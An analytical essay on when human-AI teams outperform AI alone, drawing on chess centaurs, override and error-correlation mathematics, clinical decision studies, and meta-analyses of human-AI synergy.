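The table compares chess with three other tasks. Formal proof here means proving a stated theorem in a language that lets a program check the proof line by line.

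| Feature | Chess | Formal proof | Software design | Choosing a research programme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed goal | Yes, checkmate | Yes, once somebody has stated the theorem | Partly; users change their minds when they see drafts | No; the goal is what the scientist has to choose |
| Full information | Yes, apart from the opponent's habits | Yes | No; users know things that nobody has written down | No; failed experiments often go unpublished |
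| Short list of moves | Yes, about 30 | No; fixed rules, but endless possible intermediate steps | No | No |
| Cheap exact result | Yes | Yes, from the proof checker | Partly; tests check behaviour but not whether the design is good | No; the answer may take years |
| Unlimited practice | Yes, by self-play | Largely; a system can attempt any number of statements | Partly, where good tests exist | No; past papers are a substitute |
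| Clock | Minutes per game to days per move | Usually none | Deadlines of weeks or months | Rarely a tight one |
| Ceiling on results | Yes, the draw | Partly; a proof can't be more than correct, but it can be clearer | None known | None known |

Formal proof is the field closest to chess. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives mathematical proofs as an example of "easy verification", where people can safely use a result without knowing how the machine found it. Its examples of the opposite are thalidomide, which chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term effects, and the complex debt securities that banks sold before the 2008 crash. If open-ended search alone is enough to give humans a lasting role, we would expect them to keep one in formal proof, but if having an exact, easily checked result matters more, we would expect them to lose it early.

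*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models how much human effort different tasks need. It puts frontier research and product strategy in the hardest group, because they are both new and hard to check. For a task of size E, the human effort H in that group grows as

H ~ (ν + c_v)E,

where ν is the novelty of the task and c_v is the cost of checking the output. Automatic checks reduce the cost of checking, but somebody still has to specify the new part, since a test that recognises a correct answer doesn't tell anyone what to ask for.

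This model describes how much people have to do, but it doesn't show that they do it better than an AI would. Some of what people specify is also information about what users want, which could go into the brief.

### Gwern's reply about Cowen and Kasparov

In December 2018, *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) shared on the forum LessWrong a remark by the pseudonymous writer Gwern that people would soon be only a liability in any partnership with machines. A commenter called norswap replied with the argument above, that one can't easily generalise from games with bounded options and full information to the whole range of human work. Gwern answered that Cowen and Kasparov should then not have written books telling people to generalise from exactly such games, "back when the generalization was one they liked". He thought they had encouraged complacency, since engines were always going to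 keep improving.

The charge is only partly fair to Cowen. His book *Average Is Over* used Freestyle chess as a model for future work, but according to his 2013 post, it also raised the possibility that the human would soon bring no advantage. The post extends that possibility to the labour market, imagining someone who adds real value for thirteen years by helping a program read medical scans and then one day adds nothing.

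Kasparov's views on chess and machines are hard to reconcile with offering "weak human + machine + better process" as a lesson for other fields. In Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity* (2017), he told Cowen there was "no doubt" that centaurs still beat the best engine, but also that any game covers only a very limited area of human intelligence. Collins (2017), in *Garry Kasparov’s Deep Thinking*, a review of Kasparov's book, reports that Kasparov thought chess too constrained to be the best test of machine intelligence and expected improving machines to leave the human partner with nothing to add.

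Even so, Gwern's reply shows that two advocates were inconsistent, which doesn't make chess any more like research. If Cowen and Kasparov were wrong to generalise from chess when centaurs were winning, a sceptic who generalises from it now makes the same mistake. But the reply does show that it is inconsistent to cite the 2005 Freestyle victories as evidence and then dismiss all later results because chess is only a game.

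### Chess, too, once seemed to need human intuition

People have been wrong before about which abilities are safe from machines. Shannon wrote that chess was generally considered to require thinking, and that a machine that played well would force people either to admit that thinking could be mechanical or to narrow their idea of thinking. Kasparov told Cowen that chess had been a mark of unique intelligence for centuries, until brute force turned out to be enough.

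The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, still finds chess "a useful analogy". He expects mixed teams to do best for a period, after which AI will win at tasks that depend on facts, while people keep making judgements about conflicting values. A commenter, Keith Douglas, replied that people used to think grandmaster chess was beyond machines too. Schneier's main example, immigration policy, is partly a question of who has the right to decide, and better machines wouldn't settle that. But the reply counts against the claim that research is safe from automation because it takes intuition.

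The argument from chess's features rests on more than intuition, though, and it predates Deep Blue's win over Kasparov. Shannon described the fixed goal, the perfect information, the short list of moves and the exact result 47 years before that match, and he gave the sharply defined problem as a reason to expect progress.

He also hoped that chess would serve as a wedge for attacking other problems, including translating between languages and orchestrating a melody. There is no rule for deciding when a translation is right, yet machines now translate very well. The lack of an easy, exact way to judge success may therefore slow machines' progress without stopping it.

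### Can training supply what research lacks?

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to give research something like the score of a game. They built 720,341 pairs of papers, each pair from the same field and period, and trained language models to predict from the titles and abstracts which paper in each pair had more citations. Training raised one model's accuracy from 69.7 to 82.7 percent, slightly above the 81.6 percent that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored without this training. The trained model scored 83.1 percent on papers from 2025, which was after the period covered by the training data. They then used a judge trained this way to teach another model to propose research ideas. The judge compared every idea in a batch with every other, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won.

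*TIGER* (2026) applies a similar method to the taste of a single researcher. One model rewrites an idea in neutral wording, and another scores how well it matches that researcher's preferences. A separate judge penalises faults such as inventing a gap in the literature or presenting an expected outcome as an established result. If such methods work well, AI systems will be able to practise choosing research ideas, and two of the differences between research and chess will shrink.

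They are still some way from choosing a research programme. Citations measure attention, which also goes to fashionable topics and sometimes to mistakes. A system that learns one researcher's taste will also learn her blind spots. The papers in the pairs were also finished, so somebody had already chosen the question, done the work and found something worth writing up. Predicting how readers will receive a finished paper is easier than deciding what to work on for the next five years.

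These are limits of particular training signals, and better signals may overcome them. Wei points out that people can make a task easier to verify, for example by writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests in advance. So some of the table's entries will probably change.

### Knowing when to overrule the machine

Another objection is that people may have failed in chess for a reason that applies elsewhere. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) built simulated teams from two programs: Maia, which imitates human players and was rated about 1900, and Leela, which learned purely by self-play. When the two disagreed, a third program, the manager, chose between their moves. Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish, with a draw counting as half a win.

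With Maia and a similarly strong version of Leela, the scores were:

| Player or team | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Leela alone | 0.352 |
| Maia alone | 0.400 |
| Team with a strong chess engine as manager, best result | 0.501 |
| Team with a manager that learned only which partner to trust | 0.544 |
| Team with an "oracle" manager | 0.799 |

The oracle simulated how the game would continue after each suggestion, including the opponent's replies, so no real player could match it. Shoresh and Loewenstein then paired Maia with increasingly strong versions of Leela. Both realistic managers still produced synergy at the smallest of the three gaps in strength, but neither did at the two larger ones. The oracle still found considerable gains from the much weaker Maia.

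So even in a game with a fixed goal and 30 legal moves, a weaker partner can add something. The hard part is knowing when to listen to it, and this is also true in research. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), which discusses research that scientists delegate to AI agents, argues that a team beats both its members only when the human can judge accurately when to rely on the AI and when to override it. Where results are hard to verify, this judgement takes a lot of work. To check that a statistical analysis suits the data, a researcher needs the same knowledge she would need to choose the analysis. Without a quick, exact result, she has to assess the quality of the work herself, which chess players don't have to do, and it is harder for her to do this well.

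*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* argues that when a machine is far better at some decision, a person who intervenes is more likely to make it worse than to improve it. The same person may still be useful for setting objectives, choosing tools or handling exceptions. The paper cites evidence that once strong engines were involved in chess, traditional playing skill mattered less, and skill in selecting and tuning engines mattered more. Chess gives a person little to manage above the level of the individual move, while research offers a great deal. Only experiments on such work can show whether people manage it better than an AI would.

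### What follows for both sides

If the argument from features succeeds, Amodei can't use chess to show that centaurs in software will be a brief phase. The features that make the later defeats uninformative were also present in 2005, so Scharre can't use chess to show that mixed teams will be best in combat, and Kasparov's formula for a better process loses its support outside the game.

The ways people helped chess engines mostly don't carry over to research, so their success is weak evidence that they would help AI more in fields that draw on more of their abilities than chess does. Cowen's 2013 post lists four ways they helped: steering the engine's search, noticing where engines disagree, managing the clock, and setting traps in the opponent's opening book. Research has no opponent's opening book and rarely has a time limit measured in minutes. A program can compare the answers of several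 AI systems without human help. Steering a search in research means deciding which questions are worth asking, and skill at choosing among 30 moves is little evidence of skill at that. Chess still proves that a mixed team can beat the engine alone for a time and that a better engine can end this advantage, but we can't infer from it how likely either is in another field.

If this argument is right, autonomous AI should overtake human-AI teams first where results are checkable. After chess, that means formal proof, then programming against good tests. It should overtake them much later, if at all, in choosing research programmes. AI's recent successes in mathematics fit this order. The prediction would be wrong if autonomous systems came to choose better research programmes than mixed teams do while mixed teams still led in formal proof. The same order should hold within a single project,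 so an AI system should be able to write and test the code for the hospital's tool on its own well before it can do without the analyst who notices that the tool is counting the wrong thing.

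## When can a weaker human improve a stronger AI?

A person who does worse than an AI system on average can improve its work if she is right in some cases where it is wrong. How much the team gains depends on how it combines the two contributions. The team can choose between two finished answers, average two estimates, give some cases to the human and the rest to the AI, or develop a new answer that neither had at the start. Researchers have worked out the mathematics of choosing between answers in most detail, and they know least about developing new ones, which is most of what a centaur does in research and design.

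### Choosing between two answers

Suppose the hospital's AI system reads 1,000 patient records and classifies each as a new arrival or a transfer between wards. It gets 900 right, and the analyst gets 700 of the same records right. If their errors are independent, she is as accurate on the records the AI gets wrong as on the rest. Both will then be right on 630 records and both wrong on 30. Only the analyst will be right on 70, and only the AI on 270.

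Somebody who always knew which of them to believe would get 970 right. In practice the analyst has to decide when to override the AI, and this matters only for the 340 records on which they disagree. Let r be the share of the 70 records on which she rightly overrides, and w the share of the 270 on which she wrongly does so. The team beats the AI alone only if

0.07r > 0.27w, or r/w > 27/7 ≈ 3.9.

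She must therefore override at least 3.9 times as often when she is right as when she is wrong. If she overrides on 80 percent of the 70 records where only she is right and 10 percent of the 270 where only the AI is right, she gains 56 records and loses 27, and the team gets 929 right. If she overrides on 60 percent and 20 percent instead, she gains 42 and loses 54. She still overrides three times as often when she is right, but the team gets 888 right, fewer than the 900 the AI gets alone.

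A better AI makes this much harder. If it gets 990 records right, only the analyst is right on 7 and only the AI is right on 297, so the factor rises to about 42. The earlier shares of 80 and 10 percent, which worked well, would now leave the team with about 24 fewer correct records than the AI alone. In general, the factor is the AI's odds of being right divided by the human's. Here the analyst's odds are 7:3, and the AI's rise from 9:1 to 99:1.

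The human can raise her ratio by overriding the AI only when she is nearly certain, but then she corrects few mistakes. With shares of 20 and 3 percent, her ratio is well above the factor of 3.9, yet the team gains only about six records in a thousand.

*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) proves that no method of choosing between answers can achieve complementarity, which here means beating a perfect selector that takes the better answer in every case. Overriding the AI can still be useful, because synergy has a lower threshold. In the example, complementarity requires beating 970, while synergy requires only 901.

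### Shared mistakes

The 7 percent assumed independent errors. People and AI systems often find the same cases hard, and error correlation measures how far they go wrong together. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use the standard formula

P(both wrong) = e_H·e_A + ρ√(e_H(1 − e_H)·e_A(1 − e_A)),

where e_H and e_A are the error rates of the human and the AI and ρ is the correlation. For the analyst and the 90 percent AI this comes to 0.03 + 0.137ρ. The AI is still wrong on 10 percent of the records, so each additional shared mistake removes a record that she could have corrected.

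| Error correlation | Only the human is right | Only the AI is right | Factor needed for overriding to pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.2 | 9.7% | 29.7% | 3.1 |
| 0 | 7.0% | 27.0% | 3.9 |
| 0.2 | 4.3% | 24.3% | 5.7 |
| 0.4 | 1.5% | 21.5% | 14.3 |
| 0.51 | 0% | 20.0% | None is high enough |

At a correlation of 0.51, the analyst is wrong on every record the AI gets wrong, so she can't improve the results by overriding the AI, however good her judgement is. A negative correlation means she does best where the AI does worst, and a hospital could look for this when choosing team members.

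### A threshold for combining answers by confidence

A person must know when she is right to reach the required factor. Guo and colleagues formalize this in a theorem about confidence-based aggregation, which covers any rule that combines two partners' answers and confidence levels into a team answer. A partner's "metacognitive sensitivity" is how reliably its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The best rule chooses the more confident partner's answer, after giving extra weight to the confidence of the partner with the higher sensitivity.

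According to the theorem, such a rule can beat both partners only if their error correlation is below a threshold. Above it, neither partner has good evidence in most disagreements, so the rule has too little information to improve on the better partner. For two equally accurate partners who are only slightly better than chance, the threshold is roughly equal to their accuracy. Two partners who are each right 55 percent of the time, for example, could gain if their error correlation was below about 0.55. For accurate or unequal partners, the threshold also depends on their sensitivities. The simple formula fails for the analyst and her AI because it gives a threshold of 1.4, and no correlation can exceed 1.

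More options lower the threshold, because partners then have more ways to choose different wrong answers. With K options, Guo and colleagues divide the two-option threshold by √(K − 1). For images in 16 categories, they predicted a threshold of 0.19 and observed 0.20.

The theory was tested on people and AI models that had labelled the same images. Predicted and observed team accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 across 4,000 human-AI pairs in one dataset and 0.91 across 500 pairs in another. These correlations overstate the support for the theory, because almost any theory would predict that two accurate partners make an accurate team. In the larger dataset, the predictions missed by 2.1 percentage points on average, about half the typical gain from combining. Better evidence is that the theory's threshold separated the pairs that gained from those that didn't. The 2,153 pairs below it gained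 4.2 points on average over their better member, while the 1,847 pairs above it gained 0.3, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Gains also varied with the difference between the partners' sensitivities, averaging 5.8 points where it was largest and 2.1 where it was smallest.

For pairs below the threshold, the best rule got 82.3 percent right, compared with 78.4 percent for always following the AI. That is synergy, but a formula made the choice rather than a person. A person who makes the final decision has to judge the AI's confidence as well as her own, and the AI's stated confidence may not help. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and Hou, 2026) found that human-AI teams in a question-answering game beat both people alone and AI alone. But when the person and the AI disagreed, the AI models' reported confidence was barely better than chance at showing who was right. Guo and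 colleagues also warn that their theory doesn't fit systems that are almost always confident, such as language models trained on human feedback.

Guo and colleagues suspect that shared training data and similar habits of thought put most human-AI pairs above the threshold, which would explain why teams in experiments usually fail to beat their better member. However, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* reports a reanalysis that found this conclusion too pessimistic. A more important limit for research and design is that the theorem doesn't cover discussions in which the partners generate new answers. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say such discussions may achieve larger gains.

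### Overrides in seven clinical studies

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) needs no model of confidence. It proves that if the AI is the more accurate partner and the team keeps every answer on which both agree, synergy occurs exactly when correct overrides outnumber wrong ones. This generalizes the condition 0.07r > 0.27w to any accuracies and any error correlation. However, the result is close to a restatement of what synergy means. It describes what must have happened if a pair gained, whereas Guo and colleagues' threshold is meant to predict whether a pair can gain.

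Their condition is easy to check against records of decisions, and they checked it in seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer. The last two columns below, calculated from their counts, show the share of disagreements in which the clinicians kept their own answer.

| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Team | Kept own answer when only they were right | Kept own answer when only the AI was right |
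| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 84% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 59% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 63% |
| Endoscopy, small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 66% |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 66% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 19% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 23% |

None of the seven studies shows a weaker human improving a stronger AI. In the four where the AI was stronger, the team did better than the clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone, which is augmentation without synergy. The team beat both partners in the last three studies, but there the clinicians alone were at least as accurate as the AI.

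Counts from Campagner and colleagues suggest that the clinicians in these four studies failed because they kept most of their wrong answers. Campagner and colleagues instead describe the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but the clinicians kept at least 85 percent of their correct answers. The radiologists who read knee scans needed to keep their own answer about 1.3 times as often when they were right as when they were wrong, but they managed only 1.1 times. The factor they needed was far below the analyst's 3.9 because their accuracy was close to the AI's.

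The X-ray study had the largest gain but contains only 288 decisions. The X-ray and colorectal studies used real AI systems, while the other five used simulated ones.

### How much a selector captured in chess

Diagnoses are separate cases, but on a long task each choice affects later ones. Shoresh and Loewenstein's simulated chess teams give some idea of how much harder this makes choosing. In this experiment Leela, which is known for superhuman play, moved without looking ahead, and the version in the most evenly matched team was slightly weaker than the human-like Maia.

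In that team, the "oracle" manager, which could see how each choice would play out, doubled Maia's solo score of 0.40. The best realistic manager, which saw the position but not the moves its partners suggested, achieved 36 percent of that gain. A strong chess engine that compared the two suggested moves achieved only about a quarter of it.

Making that engine stronger hardly helped. The team scored 0.48 with the engine's shallowest search and never more than 0.50 with deeper ones, although at the deepest setting the engine would have scored 0.94 by playing its own moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein think the engine favoured moves that it could have followed up well but Maia and Leela could not. A senior scientist could make the same mistake by giving her team the research plan that she would carry out best herself.

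They also looked for simple signs of when to trust each partner, such as the number of pieces left or the safety of the king. Each feature had at most a small effect, and a manager that could only add these features together always chose the same partner. The oracle seldom chose the weaker partner, which suggests that the weaker partner's good contributions were few but important. That may be why the realistic managers gained nothing from Maia once Leela was much stronger, although the oracle still benefited.

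### Averaging estimates

When the answer is a number, averaging in a weaker partner's prediction can help even if nobody knows who is right in a particular case. Suppose the hospital's AI predicts how long each patient will wait. Its predictions are typically off by 10 minutes and the analyst's by 20, with independent errors. An average that gives the AI four-fifths of the weight is typically off by about 9 minutes, because the errors partly cancel out. An equally weighted average is off by about 11, which is worse than the AI alone.

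Ferrario shows that the best weight depends on whether moving from the AI's estimate towards the human's tends to correct the AI's error. If neither partner is biased towards high or low estimates, the human deserves some weight as long as

ρ < (AI's typical error) / (human's typical error).

For the analyst the limit is 0.5. If their errors are more correlated than that, the team should ignore her estimates.

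Averaging suits forecasts and measurements, but two software designs have no midpoint, and averaging handles probabilities badly. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. A flag from either one alone means the patient has only a 6.5 percent chance of having the disease, which is too low to justify treatment. If both flag her, averaging their estimates still gives 6.5 percent, but the actual chance is 83 percent, high enough to justify treatment. The 83 percent figure depends heavily on the doctor and the AI making independent errors.

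### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the analyst expects an average wait of three hours but estimates five from the ward's log. She trusts both figures equally, so she settles on four. The AI has read the same log and also reports five. If she treats its report as new evidence, she will average three, five and five and move to 4.3 hours, even though the report gave her no new information.

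Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) describes a model of its effects by Dingwen Kong of MIT and five colleagues, to be presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The six researchers had already set out the mathematics in a February paper (Amin et al.).

Their model treats the world as a large pool of clues, of which the human has some and the AI has others. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. Precision measures how good somebody's evidence is, and is one divided by the variance of the error. Let P be the precision of what everybody knew beforehand, H that of the human's evidence and A that of the AI's, and let T = P + H + A. The average squared errors are then

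human alone: 1/(P + H)

AI alone: 1/(P + A)

human who double-counts with the AI's help: 1/T + 2λA/T².

If nothing overlapped, the team's error would be 1/T, which is lower than either partner's alone. The other term is the penalty for overlap.

The formulas show how much stronger the AI can be before the human stops improving on it. When the human's evidence is as precise as the prior knowledge, the limits are:

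| Share of the AI's evidence that the human already has | The team is best until the AI's precision reaches |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 5.7 times the human's |
| 45% | 1.5 times the human's |
| 67% | 1.1 times the human's |
| 75% or more | The team never beats both partners |

A weaker human can improve a much stronger AI, but only if most of what the AI contributes is new to her. Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap between the human's clues and the AI's depends mainly on the field and stays about the same as AI systems improve, because a better system draws more clues from the same pool. The overlap can change when AI systems gain access to a new kind of data.

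In the model, a better AI can also make the team worse, but only when overlap is more than half and the AI is weak. At 67 percent overlap, the team's error rises as the AI improves, until the AI's precision reaches 29 percent of the human's, and then falls. The human does better alone until the AI reaches 68 percent. The harm is small, at most about 2 percent more error than the human makes alone. WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, a copy of MIT's announcement, claims more broadly that where overlap and neglect are high, a more capable AI does more damage because it reinforces the person's beliefs more strongly. In the February mathematics, this is true only while the AI is weak. Beyond that point, a better AI helps the person using it, but the AI's results alone improve faster than the team's.

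A person who correctly allowed for the overlap between her evidence and the AI's would never do worse with the AI's help, and she would improve on even a very strong AI if she had some evidence it lacked. Amin and colleagues conclude that AI alone will eventually outperform people working with AI if people don't get better at using it. They suggest training people to recognise shared evidence and training AI systems to predict what people miss.

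*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) adds trust to a model of the same kind. A person who trusts a weak, redundant AI less than its accuracy warrants can do better than one who trusts it the right amount, because her distrust offsets some of the double-counting. The same distrust hurts her accuracy more when the AI is strong, so AI alone becomes the best option at a lower level of AI accuracy.

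### Dividing the work

Real experts do seem to neglect overlap. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of a 2023 working paper by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, which found that radiologists ignored the correlation between their own information and the AI's predictions, and gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own. Unless these mistakes could be corrected, the best arrangement was to give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help.

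Dividing cases this way can raise accuracy even if the analyst never overrides the AI. Suppose that four-fifths of the hospital's records are routine and one-fifth are unusual. The AI gets 95 percent of the routine records right and 70 percent of the unusual ones, while the analyst gets 65 and 90 percent. Overall, the AI still scores 90 percent and the analyst 70. If the AI handles the routine records and the analyst the unusual ones, the team scores 94 percent, and she reads only 200 records.

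A weaker human can improve a stronger AI only if the human is better on some kind of case and somebody can recognise that kind in advance. Ferrario describes a 2022 proof by Kate Donahue and colleagues that covers teams whose result on each kind of case lies between those of the two partners. Such a team can't beat its better member if that member does at least as well as the other on every kind. For example, an analyst who was 20 points worse than the AI on both routine and unusual records would have no cases to take over.

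### Developing a new answer together

On the 30 records that both the analyst and the AI got wrong, the team can succeed only by giving an answer that neither proposed. Ferrario and colleagues treat this possibility as the main difference between real collaboration and deciding whom to rely on.

In the clinical studies, clinicians sometimes corrected a mistake they shared with the AI. In the colorectal study, the clinicians and the AI started with the same wrong diagnosis 1,371 times, and the clinicians switched to the right one in 245 of those cases. They also abandoned a correct shared diagnosis 173 times, so the net gain was 72 correct diagnoses in more than 10,000 decisions. In the X-ray study, clinicians corrected 10 shared mistakes but changed 16 shared correct answers to wrong ones.

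A software design leaves much more room for new answers than a diagnosis with two options does. When the analyst objected that the tool counted transfers as arrivals, she only had to notice the fault, and the AI could then repair it. Someone who could never have built the tool can therefore improve it. In the override calculation, by contrast, a person helps only by having the right answer herself.

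Mistaken objections can still do harm, particularly if the AI system gives in to them. But a team that tests a mistaken objection and drops it loses only some time, whereas a wrong override in diagnosis loses the case for good. A weaker partner therefore has better prospects in design than in diagnosis, as long as the team can tell good objections from bad ones. No theorem yet establishes how large the gain can be. Other AI systems can also object to a draft, so a fair test of the analyst's value would compare her team with a pair of AI systems in which one criticises the other's work.

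## What do experiments with an AI-only comparison show?

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments in which people work with AI, but most have no AI-only arm, so they can't show whether the team outperforms both the person and the AI working alone. In the experiments that have one, teams usually do better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two does better alone.

Reviewers convert results to a common scale called Hedges' g so that they can compare experiments on tasks as different as diagnosing patients and writing advertisements. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups, with a correction for small samples. If marks for hospital waiting-time tools have a typical spread of 10 points, and the team averages 75 while the AI alone averages 80, the team's g against the AI is −0.5. By convention, 0.2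 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the team. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, teams did better than humans alone, with an effect size of 0.64, but worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone, with an effect size of 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

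The average combines two opposite results. When humans alone were better than the AI, the human-AI team outperformed both, with a synergy of 0.46. When the AI alone was better than humans, the team did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

In one study in the collection, adding people to the AI lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another, even though the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy were the same. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55 percent right, the AI 73 percent and the team 69 percent. On identifying birds, people alone got 81 percent right, the AI 73 percent and the team 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which would explain why people overrode it so badly on the hotel reviews.

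The loss of 0.54 is more relevant than the overall figure of 0.23 to anyone choosing between a centaur and an autonomous system today, because AI now outperforms humans on many more tasks than it did in 2023.

The kind of task also mattered. About 85 percent of the effect sizes came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and the teams' synergy on these was −0.27. On creation tasks, which had open-ended answers, it was +0.19. The university's press release, MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), described teams on many creative tasks as "often better than the best of humans or AI working independently". This is too strong. The creation result rests on only 34 effect sizes and its interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, so the meta-analysis could not establish that teams beat the better partner on creation tasks. It did find that teams did significantly better on these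 tasks than on decision tasks.

In more than 95 percent of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate sub-tasks to the human and the AI in advance. Their average synergy was +0.22, but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is so wide that this estimate is almost uninformative.

### AutoAnalysis

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 meta-analysis were classifiers and other predictive programs, not the chatbots and agents that people now work with. In October 2026 the same three researchers published a successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI. It describes a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and repeat as new studies appear.

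The search was for peer-reviewed papers in English that reported an experiment measuring people's performance with and without generative AI. It began in June 2026 with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. For each paper that qualified, an agent looked up everything the paper cited and everything that cited it, then did the same for any new papers that qualified. By 26 October this had produced 15,495 records. One agent read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403 papers. Another read the full texts, kept 420 papers and extracted 1,955 effect sizes.

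At each stage, the researchers checked 30 papers themselves and had an agent built on another company's model check 30. The agent agreed with 90 percent of the screening decisions and 83 percent of the full-text decisions, and it found no wrong averages, spreads or sample sizes. But these samples are small, and finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in up to about a tenth of all papers.

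People working with generative AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 (interval 0.45 to 0.61), but their synergy was −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). Papers could qualify without an AI-only arm, so only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, could be used to measure synergy. Eight of those experiments had unusual results, and excluding them reduces the loss to 0.20, which is still clearly different from zero.

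Almost none of the studies were in the 2024 meta-analysis, so the new result is close to an independent replication with a different kind of AI. The intervals for synergy overlap, so there is no good evidence that teams have become worse relative to their better member. But there is also no sign that AI systems that can discuss a problem in ordinary language have made synergy more common.

The estimate of augmentation is probably somewhat too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, a pattern that appears when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The synergy results showed no clear sign of this pattern.

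Teams did better by both measures when the human and the AI divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks. This fits the theory, since a weaker partner can help by taking only the cases it handles better. But higher synergy on this scale may only mean a smaller loss. The researchers also tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests. Chance alone would produce a difference in synergy this large in about one of every 32 tests. They treat the finding as a hypothesis for new experiments.

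The AI alone clearly outperformed humans alone on decision tasks, but the two performed about equally well on creation tasks. This finding is more encouraging for centaurs in research and design, because humans may not be much weaker than the models in these studies at open-ended tasks.

The pattern is similar in health care. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 studies, which found that AI generally helped clinicians, but teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those who worked in sequence with it.

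### Did the experiments give people a chance to learn?

In most of these experiments, people had little opportunity to find out when the AI was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviews the design of each experiment in the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had a single session with about 30 cases and no practice, and participants never learned the correct answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave feedback in any condition.

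Berger and colleagues compared synergy with and without this feedback, then looked separately at the studies in which the AI explained its advice. A 95 percent credible interval is a range that contains the true value with 95 percent probability, if the statistical model is right.

| Conditions | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
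| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The intervals for both positive estimates include small losses. The evidence that feedback makes a difference is stronger than the evidence that it produces synergy. Among studies with explanations, the model gives a 97 percent probability that feedback is associated with higher synergy, but feedback made no clear difference in studies without them. A plausible reason is that an explanation can persuade people even when it is wrong, and only people who see the outcomes learn which explanations to believe.

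The result is correlational because none of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally. Researchers who chose to give feedback may also have chosen easier tasks, or tasks on which people were already better than the AI. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis controlling for each of the features considered in the 2024 meta-analysis, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. But features that nobody recorded could still explain the effect, and with only ten studies, a few unusual ones could have a large influence.

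This kind of learning also has a limit. In three studies with data on individual cases, participants learned to follow a better AI more closely when they had informative signals about its performance. That reduces the loss, but people can at best match the AI unless they also learn where it fails.

People doing long, ambiguous work rarely get this kind of feedback. Berger and colleagues point out that people learn badly when feedback is noisy or delayed, as it is for a scientist choosing a research direction.

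### An experiment in which the team did best

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) found synergy on a task with a series of connected decisions. Sixty-nine people in a classroom experiment played a game of ordering stock for a shop. They earned money on each sale and paid for unsold stock. Deliveries could arrive late or never, so a bad order could cause trouble several periods later.

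Each person played up to three games based on real sales data, with a different kind of help in each. In one, a standard stock-control formula recommended an order. In another, a language model that was given the formula's recommendation suggested an order and explained its reasoning. The person chose the order in both of these games. In the remaining game, the language model chose the order, and the person could give it written guidance every four periods. Baek and colleagues also ran the formula and the language model on the same games without people.

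| Who decided | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Language model, advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| Language model, with occasional guidance from a person | 0.464 |
| Person, advised by the language model | 0.534 |

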